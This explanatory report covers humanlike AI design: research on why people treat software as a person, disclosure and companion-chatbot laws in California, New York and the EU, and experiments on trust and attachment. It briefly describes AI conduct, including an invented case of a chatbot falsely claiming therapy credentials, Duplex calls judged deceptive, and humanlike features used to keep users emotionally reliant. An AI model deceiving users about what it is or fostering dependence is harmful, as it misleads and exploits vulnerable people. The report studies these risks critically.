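# Humanlike AI design: its risks and the laws that respond to them

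## Why people respond to software as if it were a person

Humanlike AI design gives software human features, such as a name, a voice, a memory of earlier conversations or expressions of feeling. The most familiar examples are chatbots, programs that converse in ordinary language. Companies use these features because they can make software easier and more pleasant to use. Critics fear that users will rely on a system more than its reliability warrants (overtrust), or need a chatbot for comfort or company so much that it harms them or they find it hard to stop (emotional dependence). Lawmakers have responded with two kinds of rules. Disclosure rules require companies to tell users that they are dealing with a machine. Design restrictions limit what the system may say or do, regardless of what users know about it. In this report, "provider" means the company that offers the chatbot to users;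 the term in some US laws is "operator".

Anthropomorphism is a user's attribution of human qualities, such as feelings or intentions, to something that is not human. In anthropomorphic design, also called humanlike design, a developer builds human cues into a system. Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, object that robotics researchers often use one word for both, although each can occur without the other. People see moods in plain machines that were not designed to suggest them, and a robot with a modelled face can fail to suggest a mind if its cues are incomplete or conflicting. The difference matters for law because a legislature can regulate what a provider builds but cannot regulate what a user infers in the same way.

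### ELIZA

According to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*, the first chatbot was ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology between 1964 and 1966. A user typed a sentence on a typewriter linked to a distant computer, and the program searched it for keywords. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) gave the example "It seems that you hate me". One rule split the sentence around "you" and "me". Another dropped the opening, swapped the pronouns and added a stock phrase in front, which produced "What makes you think I hate you". If a sentence contained several keywords, the program used the one ranked highest in its script. If it contained none, the program printed a filler such as "Please go on", or sometimes returned to an earlier remark containing "my".

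ELIZA's rules worked on patterns of words, and the program held almost no information about the world. Weizenbaum therefore wrote a script that imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly turns a patient's statements back into questions. If a psychiatrist answers a remark about a long boat ride with "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the doctor has some purpose in asking. ELIZA's users made the same assumption about the program, and Weizenbaum argued that they themselves supplied the knowledge and insight they sensed in it.

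Weizenbaum wrote that some subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. He offered this as an observation and asked what experimental design would make such a test more rigorous. In a much-repeated story, his secretary was outraged when he mentioned that he could read the logs of all the conversations. The two reports may describe different things. Subjects who took ELIZA for a person held a false belief, which a plain statement might correct. But someone can confide in a program, and want privacy for it, while knowing that it is a program. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) defines the "ELIZA effect" as reading more understanding, empathy or intelligence into a program than its mechanisms justify, which covers both cases.

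### The Stanford experiments

In the early 1990s Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves, communication researchers at Stanford University, studied the question in the laboratory. They took a rule about how people treat each other, replaced one of the people with a computer, and tested whether the rule still held. Reeves and Nass (1996) illustrated one such rule with a telephone call. If an author calls to ask how a reader liked the book, the reader will probably be polite and say it was fine, but may give a less kind answer to a stranger who asks the same question.

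Nass, Steuer and Tauber published the computer version in 1994. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, describes the procedure of the text-only experiment. A desktop computer showed twenty facts about American culture to thirty Stanford undergraduates, all used to e-mail and word processing. The experimenter led them to believe that the computer was choosing the facts to suit what they already knew. The students then took a twelve-question test, after which the computer displayed the same score of eight correct answers to everyone, along with praise for its own teaching. They rated the sessions on 21 items, with adjectives such as "competent", "friendly" and "helpful". Ten did this on the computer that had taught them, ten on an identical computer in another room, and ten on paper.

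The researchers had removed nearly everything that might suggest a person. They used no voices or pictures, and the on-screen text used "this computer" and never "I". Still, students who answered on the teaching computer gave an average rating of 5.6, against 4.5 from those who answered on the other machine. Ratings given on the teaching computer also varied less from student to student, which the researchers took as a sign of white lies. Participants in these experiments denied that they had been polite to a machine.

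To test for gender stereotypes, the group used male and female voices, with one voice tutoring participants and another assessing the tutoring. Participants judged female-voiced computers to be better teachers of love and relationships, worse teachers of technical subjects and less effective evaluators, according to *Social science research influences computer product design*, a January 1995 release from Stanford University News Service. Nass pointed out that women's dress or behaviour could not explain the stereotype, because a black box has neither.

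Nass (1992) argued in *Computers Are Social Actors* that even people who know computers well apply social rules to them. Reeves and Nass later extended the claim to everyone, arguing that people respond this way automatically, whatever their age or experience, because human brains evolved in a world where only living things behaved socially.

Such a broad claim is hard to reconcile with Heyselaar's 2022 replication of the politeness experiment. It had 132 participants, compared with 20 in the original comparison, and both groups gave the computer an average rating of 5.7. Heyselaar's preferred explanation is that the original effect came from novelty, because even daily users in the early 1990s had rarely seen a computer behave socially. Heyselaar also acknowledges that students may now assume that all computers share their data, and so be polite on both computers. Chance may have inflated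 the original effect, since each group had only ten people.

The failed replication used a silent desktop computer with hardly any human cues, so it is much weaker evidence about fluent chatbots. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) predicts that the social response will hold for chatbots, which are newer and offer stronger cues, but this is not yet a finding. *All Too Human?* (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, 2024) describes later research in which people adjust how socially they behave to the cues a particular technology presents. If that is right, the developer's choices matter more than Reeves and Nass's universal rule suggests.

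Companies began designing social software before the argument was settled. Reeves and Nass told Microsoft in December 1992 to make its software "social and natural", and in January 1995 the company introduced Bob, a home program that showed its functions as rooms in a house. Users could choose a guide from about a dozen characters, mostly talking animals. One of them, a rat, played a guitar chord when the printer ran out of paper. Bob had no manual. Reeves reasoned that people are already good at social relations, so an interface that drew on this skill might not need one. He left open whether people would find such programs boring after a while.

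### Habit, prediction and the need for company

Psychologists were asking more broadly why people anthropomorphise anything, including pets and gods. In an influential 2007 paper, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo proposed that when people cannot see how something works inside, they reason from the knowledge that comes to mind first, which is knowledge about humans. *Anthropomorphizing Technology*, a 2021 review, divides this knowledge into the direct experience of being oneself and what one has learned about other people. Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues explain in *Mirages. On Anthropomorphism in Dialogue Systems* (2023) that, according to the theory, people may see human qualities in an object by default, then correct that impression as they learn more about it.

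Two needs make people more likely to respond to software as if it were a person. Epley and colleagues call one "effectance", the need to understand and deal effectively with one's surroundings. A user who thinks a program has intentions feels more able to predict what it will do next. The other is "sociality", the need for connection. People look for sources of connection around them and, as *Anthropomorphism of Robots* describes the theory, invent them when necessary.

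The theory has consequences for children and lonely people, two groups that recur in later legislation and research. Children know less about how machines work, so they are less able to correct the first impression that a machine is like a person. Abercrombie and colleagues give this as a possible reason why the tendency is strongest in childhood. Lonely people have a stronger motive to find a companion in whatever answers them. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants whom researchers had reminded of their own loneliness saw vaguely humanoid robots as markedly more humanlike. The experiment supports the mechanism, but it measured a judgement about robots under a passing feeling and does not show that lonely people come to harm. It does suggest that the customers with the most reason to want an artificial companion may also be the readiest to see it as a person.

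In 2012 Kim and Sundar described the process as largely mindless, meaning that cues in the interface trigger a social reaction out of habit, without any belief that the machine is human. For instance, when a program shares something personal about "itself", users tend to share something in return, even if the program's disclosure is obviously insincere. Reeves and Nass had reserved the word "anthropomorphism" for conscious belief, which excluded such reactions, but Abercrombie and colleagues treat most anthropomorphism as mindless.

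The two accounts have different implications for disclosure rules. Epley and colleagues hold that knowledge about an object can correct the tendency to see it as human. In a mindless response, the user already knows the software is a machine and reacts socially anyway. A notice that a chatbot is a machine should therefore help users who think it is human, but may do little for those who already know it isn't. Heyselaar's result hints that long familiarity can weaken the habit of responding socially, and Phillips and de Visser likewise think that exposure may limit what people attribute to robots. However, a one-line notice gives users far less exposure than thirty years of living with desktop computers.

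### Cues that developers add and cues that come from training text

For decades developers wrote humanlike cues by hand. Designers gave voice assistants such as Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa their names, voices, jokes and friendly manner. The developers of Duplex, a system for making telephone calls that Google presented in 2018, included hesitations such as "um", and Abercrombie and colleagues note that people took the caller for a human. Avatars are also deliberate cues, as are typing indicators, the moving dots that in a messaging app mean a person is composing a reply.

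Large language models introduced humanlike cues that no developer deliberately wrote. Developers train these models to predict the next word in vast quantities of text, most of it written by people, who describe their feelings, families and weekends. Akbulut and colleagues cite an analysis of common sources of training dialogue in which a fifth of the conversations contained statements that would be anthropomorphic coming from a machine, such as a claim to have cried at a film. A model trained on this material can produce the same claims. Even the word "I", which a developer had to write into a rule-based program, can come from a language model's training text.

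Deliberate and inherited cues become harder to tell apart at the next stage of development, when the developer trains the model further to shape its answers. In 2022, for example, Glaese and colleagues penalised their system for appearing to have preferences, feelings, opinions or religious beliefs. Once a developer can find a cue and train against it, leaving it in place is also a design decision. Developers may remove some cues and keep others. Abercrombie and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that, when asked about the feeling of sun on the skin, denies having a body, experiences or emotions, but does so in the first person, beginning "As an AI language model, I". Their alternative wording refers to "generative language models" and drops the pronoun.

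Developers have incomplete control over a model's humanlike cues. Training for another quality, such as helpfulness, can introduce them by accident, and models trained to deny being sentient have occasionally produced text about wanting to be free. A cue may therefore remain because the developer likes it, nobody looked for it, or an attempt to remove it failed. These possibilities complicate definitions that depend on intention. Freire and colleagues define anthropomorphic design as the deliberate introduction of human-like cues. A strict reading would exclude a warm manner that arose in training, even if the developer noticed, measured and kept it.

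### Why developers want the response

Developers still make software humanlike so that it is easier to use, which was the aim behind Bob, but they also want users to feel comfortable. *Designing Personality-Adaptive Conversational Agents for Mental Health Care* (2022) reviews evidence that people feel more at ease with a conversational program when they respond to its social cues, and that such cues can raise trust, enjoyment and satisfaction. Providers also have a commercial reason, since people who feel a connection to a system are more likely to accept it and keep using it. Abercrombie and colleagues add that automated tests of dialogue systems often score how humanlike a reply is, so developers who simply pursue good scores will also make their systems more humanlike.

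Humanlike cues do not always serve their purpose. Akbulut and colleagues note that a healthcare robot's human likeness can make patients feel ashamed and less willing to share important information. They also warn that developers may be tempted to use humanlike features to keep people emotionally reliant on a product. A provider could exploit the same trust that makes a program comfortable to use, which is why researchers later catalogued possible harms alongside humanlike features.

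The commercial motive is clearest when the relationship is the product. A companion chatbot is one that a provider builds, or a person uses, for a continuing social or emotional relationship, though each law defines the term differently. Replika is a well-known example. Such chatbots may claim to be the user's friend or to be in love with the user. The definition has to cover use as well as purpose because a general assistant that remembers past conversations and responds warmly can become someone's companion even if its provider never marketed it as one.

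## Rules that a chatbot must say it is a machine, from 2018

The first disclosure rules assumed that the harm comes from mistaking a machine for a person. Someone who takes a chatbot for a human salesperson or a fellow voter may trust it on false grounds. Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, raised this concern in 2023 when it warned of "counterfeit people", humanlike systems that provoke emotional responses and are hard to tell from real people.

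Google's Duplex brought the issue to wide attention in May 2018. At its developer conference, Google played recordings of the system telephoning a hair salon and a restaurant, where the staff who answered did not seem to realise they were talking to software. Critics called this deceptive, and within days Google promised that Duplex would identify itself. They objected to the deception itself, since nobody at the salon had lost money or become attached to the caller. A disclosure rule is well suited to preventing this kind of deception.

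### California's bot law

California's legislature was already considering a bill about bots, SB 1001, though it was not aimed at telephone calls. According to the law firm Steptoe, legislators drafted it partly to prevent election interference, such as Twitter bots posting fake news. The California Legislature's *CA SB1001* passed in 2018 and became operative on 1 July 2019. It defines a bot as an automated online account on which all or substantially all of the actions or posts are "not the result of a person". Akin Gump's *California’s New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019) gives a spam Twitter account as an example.

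The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* creates a narrow offence. Whoever uses the bot must intend to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity, in order to deceive them about the content of the message and so encourage a commercial transaction or influence a vote. The law would cover a company whose bot poses as a delighted customer and invents merits for a product. It might not cover a bot that hides its nature but describes the product truthfully, and it would not cover one that feigns friendship with no commercial or electoral aim.

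Disclosure is a defence under SB 1001, although summaries often present the law as a general duty to disclose. A person who discloses that the account is a bot is not liable under the section, as long as the notice is clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform.

The prohibition applies to bots "online", regardless of how many users a site has. Some summaries also limit the law to bots on sites with at least ten million monthly users in the United States, but that figure comes from the statute's definition of an "online platform". The statute uses that definition only to exempt companies that provide services to such platforms, including web hosts, from duties under the law.

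SB 1001 specifies no enforcer or penalty. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2018) expected the state's Attorney General, and perhaps district and city attorneys, to rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The firm thought private plaintiffs might use the same law to seek court orders and refunds. It also warned that the intent requirement would make any case harder to prove.

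Duplex would probably not have broken the law, because it made telephone calls and did not run an online account, and nothing suggests that it deceived the salon about the booking. A later bill, the California Legislature's *California AB 410* (2025), would have extended the definition of a bot to applications that a reasonable person could believe to be human. The Assembly passed it, but a Senate committee held it back on 29 August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025).

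### The companion laws of 2025

By 2025 legislators were responding to a different product, the companion chatbot. Families had sued chatbot companies over the deaths of users who had confided in chatbots, often for months. That year New York and California each passed a law requiring companion chatbots to carry notices and imposing duties towards users in crisis.

New York's law took effect in November 2025 and covers AI companions, which are systems designed to simulate a sustained human or humanlike relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. According to ABA Journal's *Just like a bad suitor, AI personalities can be dangerous*, providers must design companions to disclose that they are AI, and must offer crisis resources to users who express a wish to harm themselves. Providers must notify users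 of any age when an interaction begins and at least every three hours while it continues.

California's law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. Its definition turns on what a system can do. A companion chatbot is an AI system that gives adaptive, humanlike responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing anthropomorphic features and sustaining a relationship across several interactions. A general assistant with a memory might therefore qualify. The law exempts three kinds of product:

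- bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance;
- video-game characters that can discuss only the game, and cannot talk about mental health, self-harm or sex;
- stand-alone voice assistants that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses.

For adults, California kept the older focus on mistaken identity and requires providers to give notice only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. Skadden notes in *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) that the law does not explain how to apply this test, and suggests that companies may want to give the notice anyway because users can sue. Frei and Sparzynski report in *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users From AI Companions* (2025) that Maine adopted a similar test.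 An adult who knows that a companion is software but depends on it may be owed no notice in either state.

If the provider knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell them that they are dealing with AI and, at least every three hours, remind them that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described an earlier draft that required notice to every user at the start of each interaction and every three hours afterwards, much as in New York. The legislature narrowed both duties before passing the bill.

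The crisis provisions apply whatever the user believes. A provider may not let its companion chatbot talk to anyone unless the provider maintains a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a referral to a hotline or text line for users who express suicidal thoughts, and the provider must publish the protocol's details. From July 2027, providers must also report each year how many such referrals they made. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, which is a much clearer route to a remedy than SB 1001 offers.

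California has already rewritten the rules for minors. A second law deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors, including the three-hour reminder (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). It instead requires notices in language suited to a child, repeated "periodically during extended interactions", and limits on the chatbot's conduct. The Governor signed it on 10 September 2026. The new notice duty begins on 1 July 2027, but the amended section gives no start date for the deletion. If the deletion takes effect on 1 January 2027, as is usual in California, the state's companion chatbot law will require no periodic reminder for minors during the six months in between.

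### Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act

The European Union's rule covers many more systems than the American companion laws. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI by the start of the interaction. On 20 July, the European Commission published a fifty-page document interpreting the article, *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). Its official web page is *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). The document is not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

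The guidelines cover chatbots, voice assistants, AI companions and robotic pets, among other systems. They also cover AI agents that make bookings, which must disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. A system like Duplex would therefore have to make both disclosures when calling a restaurant in Paris, and no one would need to prove an intent to deceive.

Providers need not give notice if it is "obvious" to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person that they are interacting with a machine. Before the guidelines appeared, Frei and Sparzynski reported an argument that well-known products such as ChatGPT might be exempt on this ground, which would have removed the notice from products that many people rely on for company. A separate exception covers some systems that the law authorises for fighting crime.

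The Commission closes most of this gap in paragraphs 42 to 45. A provider that relies on the exception must identify everyone likely to use the system, including people outside its target market, and ask what an average member of that group would understand. If the group is likely to include children, elderly people or people with disabilities, the provider must assume a lower level of understanding. The Commission adds that people who know chatbots exist may still not recognise one in a conversation. It would limit the exception to cases that leave "almost no doubt" that the user is dealing with a machine, such as a coding assistant available only to professional developers or a computer-controlled character in a single-player game. A provider cannot use the exception if its chatbot is open to the general public, including vulnerable people to whom it is less obvious that the chatbot is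 a machine.

This is nearly the reverse of California's rule for adults, which requires notice only if a reasonable person would be misled. The Court of Justice could still read the exception more broadly, since a reasonably well-informed person may well know that ChatGPT is software. Until it does, a provider that omits the notice takes a considerable risk.

In paragraph 38, the Commission also rejects watermarks that only a computer can read and disclosures that appear only in terms and conditions. It considers calling a chatbot an "assistant" too ambiguous. A line such as "Services on this website use AI" is too general because it does not identify the conversation as artificial, and "this system uses LLMs" names a technology without explaining what it means for the user. A provider can comply with a visible label near the text box, a greeting in the chatbot's first message or, for a telephone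 system, a spoken statement at the start of the call.

The Commission thinks one prominent notice before a person's first interaction will usually be enough, because people stop noticing messages they see too often ("banner blindness"). But it makes an exception for riskier settings, where it says periodic reminders are "likely to be necessary" (paragraph 40). These include systems that interact with children or other vulnerable people, conversations in which users may be distressed, and AI companions, because users may form attachments or become dependent. The Commission does not specify how often the reminders should appear. A system must also disclose its nature whenever a user asks or seems likely to be confused about it.

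A provider that breaks the rule faces a fine of up to €15 million or, for a company, 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. National market surveillance authorities enforce the rule, along with the EU's AI Office for systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model. Anyone who suspects a violation can complain.

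### What a notice changes

Disclosure can greatly change people's behaviour when they would otherwise have assumed they were talking to a human. Luo, Tong, Fang and Qu tested this in a field experiment published in 2019, in which more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company received sales calls from either a person or a voice chatbot. The undisclosed chatbot sold as well as proficient staff. When it identified itself before the conversation, purchases fell by almost 80%. Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The result supports the reasoning behind SB 1001, since buyers cared whether the seller was human. It also shows how much a seller might gain by not disclosing that a caller is a chatbot.

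People can confide more when they know that their listener is a machine. In a 2014 experiment by Lucas and colleagues, people answered personal questions from a character on a screen. Those who believed that a computer was running it reported less fear of opening up than those who believed that a person was controlling it, and they showed their sadness more intensely. Frei and Sparzynski likewise report research in which knowing that a system was artificial increased trust and self-disclosure, particularly among socially anxious users. This can help someone who needs to talk about a problem, but a notice that a legislature expects to make users more guarded may make them more open instead.

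Companion users also tend to know that they are talking to a machine. *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* (Oduro, 2026) draws on more than a year of research at the institute Data & Society with clinicians, developers and people who use chatbots for emotional support. Overall, participants were not confused about the nature of chatbots, yet they found comfort and relief in them, as the idea of a mindless response would predict. Oduro concludes that telling people what they already know is not the most effective way to prevent isolation or harm. Such interviews cannot show how common confusion is among all users, especially young children, but they suggest that the standard notice does not address the problem for many of the people most attached to a chatbot.

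In February 2026 the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo went further, arguing in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that repeated reminders could do harm. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they cite studies in which people formed strong attachments to chatbots they knew were not human. They argue that people often confide in a chatbot because they expect no judgement or gossip from a machine, and that confiding deepens attachment, so a reminder could strengthen the bond it was supposed to weaken. WUWM (2026), a Milwaukee radio station, reports another of their concerns, that users may reveal intimate details without the legal protection they would have with a doctor or lawyer.

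Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also worry that these reminders could cause distress. Some users take comfort from a companion and are sad that it is not human, and Laestadius says that reminding isolated people of this may make them feel "even more alone". In the most extreme case, Campos-Castillo suggests, a reminder that the companion cannot be reached in this reality could encourage a user to think of suicide. One young person who died by suicide had written in a final message of wanting to join the chatbot.

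The evidence that reminders may fail is much stronger than the evidence that they hurt users. People become attached to chatbots even when they know they are talking to a machine, which is good evidence that knowledge alone does not prevent attachment. But the paper is an opinion piece, and the claim of harm also depends on reminders either bringing a known fact painfully to mind or prompting users to confide more than before. Both effects are plausible, but neither follows from users already knowing the fact. The final message shows that one person had the wish, but not that a reminder caused it.

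Defenders of the rules can accept much of this. But some people are deceived, and the customers in Luo and colleagues' study behaved very differently once they knew they were dealing with a chatbot. Children may need to be told more than once, and SB 243's reminder also included advice to take a break. Gaia Bernstein, a law professor at Seton Hall University, calls the New York and California laws important first steps against features that keep users engaged, which is a more modest claim than saying that notices will cure dependence.

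Others would keep reminders but change their content. Oduro wants regular disclosures that explain a system's limitations, its risks to mental health and the signs of dependence. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of Character.AI users, recommends telling users explicitly that a chatbot has no feelings and cannot replace human care. Frei and Sparzynski point to a North Carolina bill that would require companions to disclose that they are statistical models and do not experience love or lust. Such messages at least address the belief that the software cares, which a user might still hold after learning that it is a machine. None of these proposals comes with a test of whether the messages reduce dependence.

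The sharpest disagreement is about timing. Oduro would require disclosures during emotionally heavy exchanges, and the Commission treats distress and attachment as reasons for more reminders. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think reminders are most likely to hurt at those moments. An experiment could compare the same message at different points in a conversation and follow lonely users for some weeks afterwards. According to Michigan State University (2026), the two researchers want studies of how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to word them. Laestadius also wants to know when providers should pause reminders to protect users. New York requires a reminder at least every three hours, whatever the user is talking about, so providers there cannot pause them.

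## Harms attributed to humanlike design, and the experiments that tested them, from 2021

From 2021, researchers described harms that could affect even users who knew a chatbot was a machine. Experiments testing whether humanlike design causes those harms came later, most in 2025 and 2026.

### From humanlike language to harm

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), written mostly by researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, listed 21 risks. One group of risks concerned programs that converse with users. Until recently only people used language fluently, so users may assume that a fluent program has other human qualities, such as empathy, sound reasoning and a stable identity. They may then trust it with tasks that need them. In an invented example, an anxious user asks for a therapist or a friend, and the program claims to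 be a fully qualified practitioner of cognitive behavioural therapy.

The user in this example need not think the program is human. Weidinger and colleagues argue that a mindless response is enough to make people overestimate a system's competence. They rely on Kim and Sundar's finding that people found information more credible when it came from a more humanlike chatbot. That finding does not show blind trust, and Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that research on how people interact with powerful language systems was sparse.

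They also feared that conversation would draw out private information. If a user asks what to cook for dinner, a chatbot might say that it depends on their mood and ask how they are feeling. A company could use the answers for surveillance or to make its product more addictive. In one experiment they cite, people disclosed more to a humanlike chatbot than to a machine-like one. But people also confide in machines because they don't expect to be judged, so they might disclose the most to a chatbot that is humanlike only in its manner.

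Weidinger and colleagues labelled both overreliance and the exploitation of trust "anticipated", meaning that nobody had yet shown how likely they were. The only risk in this group that they labelled "observed" was that assistants with female names and voices reinforce the idea that women are there to serve. A study of five South Korean voice assistants, for example, found that all had female voices and described themselves as beautiful.

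To reduce such risks, a developer would need to know which parts of a system make it seem human. Abercrombie and colleagues traced the impression to voice, content and style, and to the roles developers give their systems. Listeners infer a speaker's age, height and personality from voice alone. Content includes opinions, expressions of empathy and claims to have eaten or cried. Style includes pleasantries that carry no information. They argue that no single cue makes a system humanlike.

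The rewritten reply about the sun on the skin removes both the word "I" and the suggestion of a mind that understands. In the original, the chatbot ends by claiming to "understand" that many people enjoy the sensation. The rewritten version ends by stating that "the data used to develop this model suggests" that they do, which gives the user the same information along with its source.

Humanlike phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" can keep users from trusting a doubtful answer too much. Abercrombie and colleagues therefore ask developers to judge which humanlike cues suit a given use and do not propose banning them all. They wrote a position paper and did not test whether users who saw the rewritten reply would trust the system less.

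Akbulut and colleagues extended the list of cues to 19 features, including some from robotics, and described how the features might lead to harm.

| Kind of feature | Features |
|---|---|
| What the system says about itself | Using "I" or "my"; a personal history; internal states such as sadness; being human or sentient; preferences and opinions; needs and desires; physical needs such as sleep; belonging to a human group |
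| What it says about the user | Feelings towards the user; a relationship, such as best friend; similarity to the user; memory of what the user has said; dependence on the user |
| Form and name | A humanlike avatar, face, voice, movement or name; an appearance that suggests a human group |

In their account the features cause harm through trust and emotional attachment. Trust is no problem if it matches what a system can do. They object to trust that rests on a feeling of closeness, which is no guide to whether an answer is correct. Attachment gives the system, and the company behind it, influence over what a user thinks and feels. They describe five harms that could follow:

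- Users tell the chatbot things they would normally tell only a close friend or partner, and may be unable to withdraw the information later.
- They adopt a beloved companion's views or leave decisions to it, which undermines their autonomy even if nobody meant to manipulate them.
- They rely on it in a mental health crisis, or for medical or legal advice, and it fails them when a mistake is most costly.
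- They expect it to behave like a friend or partner, and feel betrayed when it produces nonsense.
- They believe that its professed needs are real, feel guilty about neglecting it and give up time to look after it.

Akbulut and colleagues call these "observed and near-term" harms but do not separate the observed ones from the near-term ones. Their evidence includes users' own accounts, which can show that someone had an experience but not how common it is or which feature caused it. They describe three wider harms as hypothetical: people might abandon difficult human relationships for easy artificial ones, retreat into narrow beliefs that an agreeable assistant always confirms, or become socially unfulfilled in large numbers. The researchers think these possibilities justify precaution but cannot guide AI development on their own.

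A humanlike feature can cause these harms only if it makes the system seem human and that impression then increases trust or attachment enough to hurt the user. An experiment can support one of these steps without establishing the others.

### Seeming human and being trusted

To measure how often chatbots behave in humanlike ways, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, built a test called AnthroBench. It covers 14 behaviours, most of them from the earlier lists. A language model plays the user and holds 960 conversations with the system under test, each five exchanges long. Three other models then check every reply, and a behaviour counts as present if at least two of them detect it. (The program simply counts first-person pronouns.)

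The four systems tested, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, all dated from 2024 and behaved much alike. They seldom claimed to have bodies, but they often used "I" and built rapport with the user. Only first-person pronouns and validation, which means affirming the user's feelings or views, appeared in more than half of the replies from every system. Humanlike behaviour was most frequent in conversations about friendship and life coaching. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening exchange, so a single-question test would miss many of them.

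To test whether these behaviours affect real people, the researchers also asked 1,101 adults to talk for 10 to 20 minutes with a version of Gemini instructed to show either many of the behaviours or few. On a five-point scale of human likeness, the version showing many scored 4 on average and the version showing few scored 3.25. This is good evidence that the behaviours together make a chatbot seem more human. The instructions changed many behaviours at once, so the result does not show which matter most, and the researchers did not measure harm. The test also used only English and one kind of simulated user.

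A chatbot can seem more human without becoming more trusted. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) first asked 1,100 people in ten countries what had made a chatbot seem human or not. About a third mentioned the flow of the conversation, and over a fifth mentioned the speed of the chatbot's replies. Fewer than one in 200 mentioned consciousness or a soul.

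The researchers then varied such cues for 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. Some participants talked to a chatbot with a human name, informal language and replies of uneven speed and length. Others talked to one that was warm and asked friendly follow-up questions. Further groups got both sets of cues or neither. All participants knew they were talking to a machine. The most humanlike version scored 0.39 points higher than the plainest on a five-point scale of human likeness.

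The researchers measured trust with a game, played for real rewards, in which participants decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot. Participants entrusted almost identical amounts to the most and least humanlike versions. A further test ruled out an average difference as large as a fifth of a standard deviation, which researchers usually regard as small. Participants wrote more to the humanlike chatbot, by a quarter of a standard deviation, but it also wrote more to them. They did not rate it as more competent or intelligent, which may explain why they did not trust it more.

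Average effects can hide differences between countries. In Brazil, humanlike cues were associated with higher self-reported trust, while in Japan, a human name and informal style without added warmth lowered it. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues treat these results as exploratory because each group had only about 100 people per country.

The finding counts against the claim that humanlike design always increases trust, but it does not show that overtrust is rare. Participants had short conversations about harmless everyday topics, and the researchers did not let the chatbot deceive them. Entrusting points in a game is also different from following bad medical advice. In *CompanionSim* (2026), people who read artificial conversations liked and trusted chatbots less when the chatbots behaved like companions. But those readers were judging someone else's conversation, and may feel differently about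 a chatbot that has been kind to them.

### Attachment, loneliness and time

Attachment takes time to develop, so short experiments are poorly suited to detecting it. In the most informative trial so far, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues recruited 2,028 adults, representative of the UK population, to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025).

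The researchers identified a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship, then altered the chatbot's manner by adding or subtracting measured amounts of that pattern. At one extreme the model was warm, joked, professed emotions and claimed to have lived experiences, and at the other it was cold and formal. They separately randomised whether participants discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the model could draw on earlier conversations.

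People given relationship-seeking models became more attached than those given relationship-avoiding ones. On 100-point scales, they rated their sadness when conversations ended 6 points higher, their sense that the model understood them 10 points higher, and their reliance on it nearly 3 points higher. They were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in the future. The effects were strongest for a moderately warm model, and the most intense version put people off. The researchers estimated that typical models released in 2025 were already fairly close to that moderate level.

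Participants remained attached to the relationship-seeking models even as the models' appeal faded. In the first session, people found these models 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. The researchers looked for individuals who liked the chatbot less over time yet became sadder at parting from it, a pattern they regard as an early sign of dependence. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed this pattern. The pattern is not a diagnosis, and sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access.

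Although people became more attached, Kirk and colleagues found no effect of relationship-seeking after four weeks on emotional health (a combined measure of depression, anxiety and well-being) or on loneliness and social connection. For emotional health, they could rule out an average change of more than about a twentieth of a standard deviation. People's mood rose slightly after conversations, but this effect shrank over the month, and the researchers found no other benefit. Those who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. A comparison with 1,506 people who had only one conversation suggests that talking about politics helped and talking about feelings made no difference, but the researchers did not assign people to the two trials at random.

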